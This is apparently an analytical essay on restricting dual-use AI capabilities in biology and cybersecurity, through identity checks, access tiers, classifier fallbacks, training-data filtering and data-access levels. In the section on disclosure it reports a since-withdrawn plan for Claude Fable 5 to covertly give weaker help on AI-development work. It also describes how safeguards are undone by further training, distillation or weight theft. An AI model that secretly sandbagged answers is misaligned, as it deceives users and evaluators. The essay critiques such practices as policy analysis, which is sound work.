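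*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a scheme that relies more on institutions. It covers specialised AI tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules. No software can reliably predict whether a new protein will be dangerous, so Feldman and colleagues would judge the user as well as the output. They model the scheme on the "Know Your Customer" rules, which require banks to verify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions.

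In the first tier, researchers apply through their university, company or other institution, which confirms their identity and vouches for the proposed use. The tool's host decides which institutions to trust. It also excludes people on government sanctions lists and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. The second tier screens the tool's output for similarity to known hazards. A researcher who declared work on flu vaccines may have a good reason to produce a sequence that resembles a viral protein, but someone who declared work on mitochondrial genomes would face questions about it. The third tier monitors use over time for suspicious patterns, and a person must review the case before the host suspends or revokes access.

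A university knows its staff much better than an AI company does. But it benefits from their grants and publications, which gives it a reason to vouch for them, and it can't see what they do with the tool. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and make the host responsible for monitoring. Under their scheme, an entire institution could lose access for vouching carelessly. That would give it a strong incentive to check people, though it could also punish thousands of harmless researchers for the misconduct of a few.

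NTI, a security organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, bases the checks on the tool. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four risk levels and distinguishes two kinds of access. Users may download the full model, or send requests through an application programming interface (API) while the model stays on the developer's servers.

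| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Everyone | Everyone |
| Low | General model of proteins or genomes that no experiment has validated | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| Medium | Designs variants of a virus common in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
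| High | Uses genomes of high-risk pathogens and new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

The required check is one level lower for access through an API, because the developer can watch how people use the tool and keep its safeguards in place. Someone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and share it with others. Carter and Butchello also argue that an API makes tools available to more people, since users don't need powerful computers or as much technical expertise.

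The least strict check may require only an institutional email address. A stricter one might include a video call or government identification, and evidence that the person belongs to the scientific community. In the strictest, the developer would examine a grant or other project documents, or contact a colleague who knows the plans. When a customer orders a sequence that resembles a pathogen's, companies that sell synthetic DNA already go further, and often ask an institution's biosafety officer to sign.

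Linking access to a project is probably the most useful of these ideas for experts. It limits a virologist to questions necessary for the project, whereas a credential can give access to every question in virology. But developers have to understand the science well enough to judge which questions are necessary. Carter and Butchello warn that some developers, particularly those with few resources or high staff turnover, could find even simple checks difficult to maintain.

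### Access programmes for computer security

Access under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program depends partly on the person and partly on the kind of work. Its highest tiers are for organisations whose staff attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware and confirming software flaws | No default limit |
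| Red Team | Organisations whose testers do offensive work | Authorised attacks and development of exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 |

The checks take longer as the risk increases. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks. It sets no target for the Specialized tier, where it works with the US government to vet every organisation. Red Team members also need background checks, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outgoing network traffic. However, organisations attest to these controls themselves, so Anthropic partly relies on their honesty.

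In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The programme therefore still checks for stated malicious intent after a user passes the identity gate, so even a certified tester who announces a plan to extort someone should get no help.

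Members can use their access only for their own organisation's security unless Anthropic separately approves outside work. In an approved managed service, a security firm's staff use Claude for a client, who receives a finished report or other product but never sends instructions to the model or sees its raw output. Without these restrictions, one vetted firm could pass its access on to any number of customers whom Anthropic had never checked.

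OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. The programme blocked less defensive work, but OpenAI still prohibited data theft, malware and destructive or unauthorised testing. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work, for users who passed further checks. It warned that access might be more limited for customers who did not let it retain data.

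To unlock similar work, Anthropic mainly changes the safeguards around models that it also sells to others, while OpenAI has trained a separate, more permissive model. Both companies can withdraw access because the models stay on a server.

Project Glasswing provides the clearest evidence that such programmes help defenders. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that the project's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were of high or critical severity.

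These are large benefits, even if the partners would have found some of the flaws without Claude. But they came from a small group of organisations that Anthropic chose for their importance, so they don't show how well a check works on thousands of unfamiliar applicants. To judge the expanded programme, outsiders would also need to know how many members misused their access.

### Access programmes for biology

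The Life Sciences Verification Program is Anthropic's equivalent for biologists. Approved participants can use Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while its other safeguards stay in place. The ordinary version, Fable 5.1, sends questions about life sciences research and development to a different model. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to admit more of the field later. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer model that vetted organisations can also get through Anthropic's verification programmes.

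OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of the company's services to select institutions that already have service agreements with it. When choosing them, OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other signs of good governance. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

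In April 2026 OpenAI also introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and drug discovery. It initially offered the model to qualified business customers in the United States.

Neither company lets individual biologists qualify as easily as individual security researchers. One reason may be that misuse of biology could do more harm, since a pandemic could kill people everywhere. A biologist also usually needs a laboratory to use the answers, so requiring an institutional affiliation excludes fewer legitimate projects. But this second reason is weaker for biologists who work only on computers, such as someone who analyses published genomes at home.

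The programmes also have different aims from the safeguards against novices. A classifier meant to stop novices can work without knowing who the users are, but a company that offers expert help has to decide which experts to trust. It has to judge scientists like those in Anthropic's September report, whose employers were real but whose purposes remained unclear.

### Nationality

In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls gate access by nationality or location instead of professional record.

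The government later lifted the controls. The journalist Graham Turner reported that Anthropic was preparing to restore global access to Fable 5. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to some US organisations, which suggests that users in the US had also lost access. Mythos 5.1 was also available only to US organisations at first, although Anthropic was working with the government to add international partners.

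Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. A gate based on this principle could admit one researcher and refuse another because of their nationalities, even if they work in the same lab on the same project and both have a record of safe work.

Nationality is poor evidence of an individual's intentions. Suppose that two-thirds of a model's benign users and 80 per cent of its malicious users live outside the United States. A rule that admits only people in the United States would admit 33 per cent of the benign users and 20 per cent of the malicious ones. In the earlier threshold model, this corresponds to a *d* of only about 0.4.

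The rule makes more sense if the concern is a foreign government. A scientist who intends no harm may still have to comply if the state demands access to an account or its results. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists this risk among its reasons for refusing an organisation. The company also considers whether someone could divert a model's abilities to another use, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

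These questions concern an organisation's legal environment and customers, which are more specific than its nationality, so a developer can treat a foreign hospital differently from a foreign weapons laboratory. A blanket control on foreign organisations is easier to enforce, but it blocks both and does not stop a malicious expert in the developer's own country.

### The credentialed insider

The 2001 anthrax letters are the main example of an attack that seems to have come from inside a country's own defences. Someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

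In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins had carried out the attack alone. Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where he worked on anthrax vaccines. He had helped investigators examine evidence early in the case. He died by suicide in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence against him.

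The Justice Department relied partly on genetic evidence that linked the spores in the letters to a flask in Ivins's care. It also cited circumstantial evidence, including his unusual night-time hours in the laboratory. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the scientific part of the investigation and reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but less conclusive than the department had claimed. The committee found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and it took no position on Ivins's guilt.

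If the Justice Department was right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker had exactly the job, training and authorisation that an identity gate looks for. If it was wrong, the attacker may still have been an insider, because relatively few laboratories held the strain found in the letters, but it would be much less clear which checks failed.

A separate panel of behavioural experts examined Ivins's psychiatric records and supported the department's case. It concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if officials had known about it. More thorough vetting might have kept him out. But an AI company has no right to most people's medical records, and a rule that excluded everyone with a psychiatric history would turn away many harmless scientists and discourage others from seeking treatment.

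The background checks in Anthropic's Red Team tier may reveal a criminal record or a false claim about past employment, but they can't identify someone who intends misuse and has never done anything wrong before.

Such a person would also have been hard to detect through monitoring. Feldman and colleagues look for a mismatch between a user's declared project and actual use. A vaccine scientist who studies anthrax has a legitimate reason to ask about it, so many of the questions an attacker would need to ask would fit the project. Monitors would have to look for other signs, such as work on a part of the subject that the project does not involve.

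Limiting each grant of access to one project would at least reduce what an insider could get without attracting attention. Sensitive requests could also require a colleague's approval. This would slow down everyone's work, so it is easier to justify for a few of the most dangerous abilities than for a whole field.

An insider who has worked with a pathogen for decades may have little need for the model. Identity gates are more useful against an insider who wants help outside their own specialty, as the head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme would have. For this reason, a credential in one branch of biology should not automatically give access to help with the others.

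### Borrowed, stolen and resold accounts

An identity check covers the person who applies for access, but someone else may later use the account. A thief can steal an account, an account holder can lend one, and a business can sell access to people the developer has not checked.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some attempts to misuse its models involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers. This misuse is hard to detect if the developer can't monitor use, because the account itself is legitimate. A vetted account would be especially valuable to a thief because it has fewer restrictions.

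Even a low rate of account theft matters in a large programme. If a programme has 50,000 accounts and thieves take over 1 in 10,000 each year, the developer should expect five stolen accounts a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is more than 99 per cent. Cutting the number of accounts to 500 reduces the expected number of thefts to 0.05 a year. The limits of 75 and 25 users in Anthropic's higher tiers therefore reduce the risk of theft even if every approved person is honest.

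Better authentication and short-lived keys make theft harder. If access also requires a device that the employer controls, a stolen password alone is not enough. But none of these measures stops a member who willingly uses the account on someone else's behalf. To catch this, the developer would have to notice a change in working hours, location or subject, but a careful accomplice could copy questions into the model and pass back the answers.

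Resale also undermines the check, because a reseller can have a genuine company, payment method and address while its customers remain anonymous. The chikungunya researchers in Anthropic's September report reached Claude through an intermediary that regained access soon after a ban. The Cyber Verification Program has a separate approval for outside services, but this addresses the problem only for companies that follow the rules or that the developer catches breaking them.

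Feldman and colleagues want the hosts of biological tools to share a list of users and institutions that have lost access. Otherwise someone banned by one host can move to another. A shared list would make a ban much more effective against a person who uses a real name. It would work less well against an intermediary that can register a new company, unless the hosts also identify the people who own and run that company.

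### Legitimate people without an institution

An identity gate refuses some harmless people because they have no employer, certificate or publication to show. They include independent researchers, staff of new companies, hobbyists who maintain widely used software and scientists in countries without a recognised certification system.

A gate can have a high overall pass rate and still refuse most legitimate applicants who don't belong to an established institution. Suppose 95 per cent of legitimate applicants do belong to one, and the gate admits 95 per cent of them but only 20 per cent of the rest. Its overall pass rate is about 91 per cent, the same as for the best gate in the earlier table, but it refuses 80 per cent of the applicants without an institution. The old test of child-resistant packaging missed a similar problem because its panel left out older adults.

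Carter and Butchello interviewed experts who worried that common signs of legitimacy favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Wybitul notes that some certificates exist only in certain countries, and suggests that developers work with regional authorities and approve people manually in the meantime.

Feldman and colleagues are less worried, arguing that someone who has no institutional affiliation and does no advanced biological research has little reason to use a tool that could design dangerous pathogens. Most useful designs also need laboratory testing, which usually requires an institution or a collaborator. The argument is persuasive for the most dangerous tools, but less so for a general chatbot, which people may use to read biology papers, analyse public data or understand a failed experiment.

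Their remedy is sponsorship. A university could apply on behalf of a visiting scholar, collaborator or independent researcher, check the proposed use and take responsibility for oversight. If the person misused the tool, the sponsor's standing would suffer.

Sponsorship would work well for people who already have contacts in a university. But an institution has little to gain from sponsoring a stranger and could lose access for its own staff. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a refusal to sponsor someone is a further signal of risk. The signal is weak because an institution may refuse only because it doesn't know the person or has no time to check. A developer that treated the refusal as evidence of danger would penalise people for lacking connections.

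In computer security, Anthropic also lets independent researchers, maintainers of open-source software and people who report flaws for rewards apply for Defense access in their own names. They can't apply for the higher tiers, even if they have offensive security certifications, although some could register a company and apply later. The restriction limits the damage a single unsupervised person could do, but it also excludes some capable testers.

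Small companies may also be at a disadvantage against competitors with better access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies, by granting access selectively, help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. A security firm's success used to depend largely on its people, data and equipment, and now also depends on a supplier's approval.

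That power is a good reason to let rejected applicants appeal. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and they keep any lower tier they qualified for. A second application can supply a missing document, but Anthropic still decides. It also reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion.

A fairer system would tell applicants why they were refused and let them appeal to a different reviewer. If developers worry that detailed reasons would teach attackers what to fake, they could usually name the type of problem, such as an unconfirmed employer, without revealing how they detected it. Appeals would matter even more under a shared exclusion list, because one company's mistake could shut a harmless person out of every major tool.

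Carter and Butchello would sometimes accept a reasonable explanation from a person who lacks the usual evidence, and one of the experts they interviewed wanted a human to make such decisions. Human judgement can help a scientist whose university has no informative website, but a persuasive attacker could exploit it. A developer could respond by giving new or unusual applicants narrower access at first and extending it as they build up a record.

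### The privacy cost of monitoring

Identity is imperfect evidence of trustworthiness, so these programmes depend on monitoring their members, who give up privacy that other customers may be able to keep. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as an exchange in which security specialists accept closer surveillance to use Claude without its filters.

The records can be very sensitive. A security team's conversations, for example, may describe unfixed flaws. Identity checks could make a leak more damaging because they connect these conversations to real names. Wybitul warns about both surveillance and leaks, and recommends analysis methods that protect users' privacy.

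Most of the people a monitoring system flags will be innocent. Suppose a programme has 50,000 users, one of whom is malicious. A system that flags 90 per cent of malicious users and 1 per cent of benign ones will flag about 500 harmless people and have a 90 per cent chance of flagging the malicious one. Feldman and colleagues would require human review before a suspension. This would protect many of those 500 from losing access, but a reviewer would have to read their work.

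Anthropic plans to solve this for businesses with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in cloud systems that the customer controls. Anthropic would still detect misuse automatically, but by default the customer would do any human review. The company developed the system with more than 100 customers and began planning a phased introduction for autumn 2026. Until it is ready, members of the Cyber Verification Program who are already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work.

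The customer's own reviewers may be better than Anthropic's at recognising a dishonest employee, because they know which projects the person is working on and can ask a manager whether an unusual request makes sense. They can also investigate without sending trade secrets to an outside company. But this offers little protection if the organisation is malicious or its managers are involved, because the warnings would go to the people they are about.

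## Gating by model capability

A capability gate treats all general users alike, so the developer does not have to guess a user's purpose, check credentials or watch for dishonest employees. A malicious expert who works at a vaccine company gets no more help than any other general user.

The vaccine researcher and the student get no help either. A perfect capability gate has a leak rate of zero and a pass rate of zero for the ability it withholds. The harm to legitimate users depends on how many of them need that ability and how much they lose without it. The loss can be large. Anthropic reports that its own protein designers did parts of drug design about ten times faster with Claude Mythos 5. Claude Fable 5 is the same model, but its safeguards keep the general public from using it for such work.

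### Data, model and service

A developer can keep a model from learning an ability by leaving the relevant material out of its training data. This is hard for an attacker to reverse, but also for the developer if a vetted user later needs the ability.

The developer can also alter the model after it has learned the material. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal processing when it handles harmful subjects. The knowledge often remains in the model, however. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo the effects of existing methods of this kind.

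Finally, the developer can leave the model as it is and restrict the service around it, for example with a classifier that intercepts requests. This is the easiest gate to adjust, and the developer can relax it for only some users. But it works only while the developer controls every copy of the model.

### Claude Fable 5's fallbacks

Anthropic built its gate into the service when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough, because models had become better at real scientific work and it was worried about well-resourced attackers. In one test, its new models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained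 them for the task.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes an exercise that bears more directly on expertise. Six biologists with doctorates, three of whom specialised in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models, and each pair planned a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all the specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

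Six teams are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a model can give a trained scientist expertise from a neighbouring specialty. A safeguard against novices would not address this. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for new weapons, though much less clearly than earlier models had. The company still restricted the biology abilities of the public version.

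When Fable 5's classifier detects a restricted request, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and Claude Opus 5 by August. At first the classifier caught almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback, but that figure covers all subjects, and biologists could have had a fallback in nearly every session.

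Falling back to a weaker model inconveniences honest users less than a refusal, because they still get that model's help. It also protects less, since attackers get the same help, and Opus 5 was able to draft the grant application on orthopoxviruses in about an hour. Each time Anthropic replaces the fallback model with a better one, everyone can do more in the restricted subjects.

### The safety margin

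Anthropic's diagram of the classifier arranges requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests in between. The classifier blocks everything on the harmful side of a boundary. Anthropic places this boundary within the harmless part of the range, so the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely benign, which make up the safety margin.

A margin allows for classifier errors in the attacker's favour. If an attacker rewords a dual-use question to look slightly more innocent, the classifier may still place it in the margin and block it. A wide margin also let Anthropic release the model before it had a precise classifier. Anthropic estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

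Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the update of 7 August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms, test results and coursework, and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

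Patients and students benefited first because many of their questions had been in the safety margin. A more precise classifier could allow those questions without allowing anything Anthropic meant to restrict. It would not help professional biologists, because they ask dual-use questions that Anthropic meant to block. To help them, Anthropic would have to change what it restricts or find out who is asking, which is the purpose of its access programme for biologists. The student with the failed virus culture also gained nothing, because the question is about virology.

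Suppose 1,000 biology questions a day trigger a fallback, 900 from patients and students and 100 from professional biologists. If an update lets through 850 of the questions from patients and students but none from the biologists, fallbacks drop by 85 per cent and the biologists notice no change.

The real reduction may be smaller than the headline figure. In September Anthropic described the reduction as 85 per cent for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If that figure covers only those requests, the total in the example would fall by 76.5 per cent.

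Broad gates also have a commercial cost. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes safeguard interventions as a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

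Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it can do). Every difference between them comes from their safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November.

Routing some requests to another model saves the company from training a separate model for each group and lets it move the boundary without retraining the main model. For example, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, while requests to write exploits still go to an Opus model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models says the company chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the new model was better at such work. Even so, it expected Claude Code users to see about 60 per cent fewer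 interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. A wider margin need not cause more blocks if the classifier improves or the developer permits a whole category of work.

The public model still has all the restricted abilities, so anyone who stole its weights could use them without the classifiers. In June Anthropic thought that a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biology abilities, though the company did not believe such attackers were prioritising this. State weapons programmes are also among the malicious experts who could make most use of those abilities.

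Attackers can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect signs of this because a distilled model could have much of Fable's ability without any of its safeguards.

### Whether users should know

Anthropic planned to tell users when a biology question triggered a fallback in Fable 5, but not when the model withheld help with advanced AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The original 319-page system card disclosed that Fable 5 would still answer requests about work such as building the infrastructure to train large models, but would deliberately give less effective help without any sign to the user. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of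 traffic.

Anthropic worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Critics objected within hours of the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, said the company would still use its best model for the same research, increasing its advantage over everyone else.

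Anthropic apologised the next day. It replaced the hidden limits with visible fallbacks to an Opus model and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. This addressed the objection to secrecy but not Howard's objection. Willison (2026), who writes about software, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction.

Hiding a capability gate might slow attackers, but only those who cannot recognise a poor answer. Attackers who see a notice know that the attempt has failed and can reword the request, whereas without one they might waste weeks on a poor answer. A malicious expert might still notice the problem, though a student probably would not. Hidden weakening therefore makes the gate depend partly on attackers lacking skill, and it harms the benign novices who most need reliable answers.

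In medicine or laboratory safety, someone could be hurt by acting on an answer that the developer deliberately made worse. Even if the developer intervened in only 0.03 per cent of requests, 300 of every million would get weakened answers, and nobody could tell which ones. Harmless users caught by mistake would have no reason to complain, so the developer would learn less about its false positives.

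Researchers who test models also need to know when a safeguard has switched the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task. If Anthropic had hidden the switch completely, evaluators could have mistaken the effect of the safeguard for a limit of the model.

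A developer can tell users that it has withheld an ability without revealing which words triggered the classifier. Anthropic's API comes close to this when it blocks a request and gives a general category as the reason. Secrecy is much harder to justify for a whole field of legitimate work than for a particular account whose user investigators have strong evidence is planning an attack, since few honest users would be affected in that case.

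### Removing material from the training data

A model cannot provide a fact that it never learned and cannot work out. To test whether developers could use this as a safeguard, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with dual-use biology removed. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, and were much less capable than leading models.

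The researchers searched the training documents for terms associated with the subject and flagged those with at least two such terms, which were between 8 and 10 per cent of the total. One version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. Another version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the last phase of training, and kept nearly half of them. Filtering accounted for less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

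The researchers measured the effect with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. In a version of the test where the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they could guess from the way the answers were written.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models largely resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had rarely withstood more than a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text did not restore that knowledge either, although it quickly weakened circuit breaking.

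O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in abilities unrelated to the knowledge they were trying to remove, including common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and knowledge of 53 subjects outside biology. Their main test of harmless biology used school and college questions but left out virology and medical genomics, which overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that filtering can spare most users, but little evidence that it can spare virologists. One question that the filtered models were supposed to fail was which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A gene therapist might need the answer, yet a model's failure to give it counts as success for the filter. Both filtering and Fable 5's classifier can leave elementary biology unrestricted much more easily than professional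 research.

Filtering a model's training data does not stop it from using information in a user's prompt or in search results. In one study, filtered models could answer well when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking made them worse at this, but no defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an attacker can find the right document, a model that reads it may add little. This argument is more convincing for experts than for novices, who may find a paper and not understand it. A model that can explain the paper and apply it to a novice's problem could still provide uplift.

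A developer that controls access to its model could make use of the same weakness. It could train the model without dual-use material and connect it to a database of that material only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get the missing knowledge from the database, and someone who stole the weights would not have it.

The resistance to further training also has limits. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good training data. The harmless data and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, and assembling dangerous material would take considerable expertise. So a filtered model's protection depends partly on attackers lacking skill or money, and a state programme with its own scientists and laboratory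 records might have both.

The results may not apply unchanged to the leading models of late 2026. The study used small models that had not been trained as chatbots, and it measured factual knowledge rather than practical help. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remains.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose restricting dangerous data before AI developers can obtain it. Their main concern is specialised models that learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that these models have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse a request, so any safeguard has to come from outside the model.

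There is some evidence that leaving out data works for such models. The developers of ESM3, which designs proteins, excluded viral proteins from its training data, and the model did noticeably worse on tasks related to viruses. The developers of Evo 2, which models genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), and the model did poorly on tasks about viruses that infect humans. But when other researchers trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses, it improved, including at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Excluding data therefore provides limited protection while other people can still get it.

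Bloomfield and colleagues divide biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much the data could help a model acquire dangerous abilities.

| Level | Data it covers | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive or avoid detection | Users with accredited identities |
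| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Variants with enhanced versions of such properties, from virus families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

For the upper levels, researchers would run their software on a secure computing system instead of downloading the data. Staff could check results before releasing them and block the export of models trained on the most hazardous material. In 2012 the experts who discussed the H5N1 papers doubted that anyone could quickly set up restricted sharing. Health researchers have since built secure systems of this kind for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

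The proposal would control who can get the data in order to limit the capabilities of models that other people train. Legitimate scientists could still work with restricted data, but they would face paperwork and delay. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data. They want guaranteed response times, an independent board to write clear rules, and appeals to a neutral body. They would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing could save lives.

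The rules would cover only new data and leave already published sequences available, so their benefit depends on how much of the most useful information has yet to be produced. The levels also assume that models need laboratory measurements to learn what a virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If future models can learn transmissibility in the same way, the strictest controls may be on the wrong data.

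### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot make users keep a classifier, verify their identity or accept monitoring of their requests. Users can also train away refusals, and nobody can recall the copies if a danger emerges later. This rules out most of the gates that companies use on closed models. A developer that wants to release the weights can mainly control what the model knows, which is why O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on training data.

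Open-weight models can also reduce the benefit of gating a closed model. Suppose a skilled attacker has a 2 per cent chance of success without AI and a 10 per cent chance with the best closed model. If no other model can help, a perfect gate on the closed model reduces the attacker's chance by 8 percentage points. If an open model would give the attacker an 8 per cent chance, the gate reduces the chance by only 2 points. Once an open model is as helpful as the closed one, the gate has no effect on the chance of success for an attacker who can use the open model.

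The burden on legitimate users also falls, because they can use the open model too, but it may not fall as far. A hospital may bar its staff from installing an unapproved model, and a small laboratory may lack the equipment to run one. Attackers can face similar obstacles, but those seen in Britain in autumn 2026 were already using cheap open models.

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues put the lag between open and closed models at 6 to 12 months. If an open model catches up after nine months, a gate on a closed model delays attackers' access by nine months. The delay is valuable mainly if people use it to fix software, improve the screening of DNA orders or prepare vaccines.

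A general comparison between models can be misleading, however. An open model might match a closed one at programming but have little knowledge of virology because its developer filtered the training data. In that case, the closed model's biology gate would keep most of its value. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controls on the most dangerous data could make it safer to release other models openly. But a single unfiltered release of a sufficiently capable open model could end this protection.
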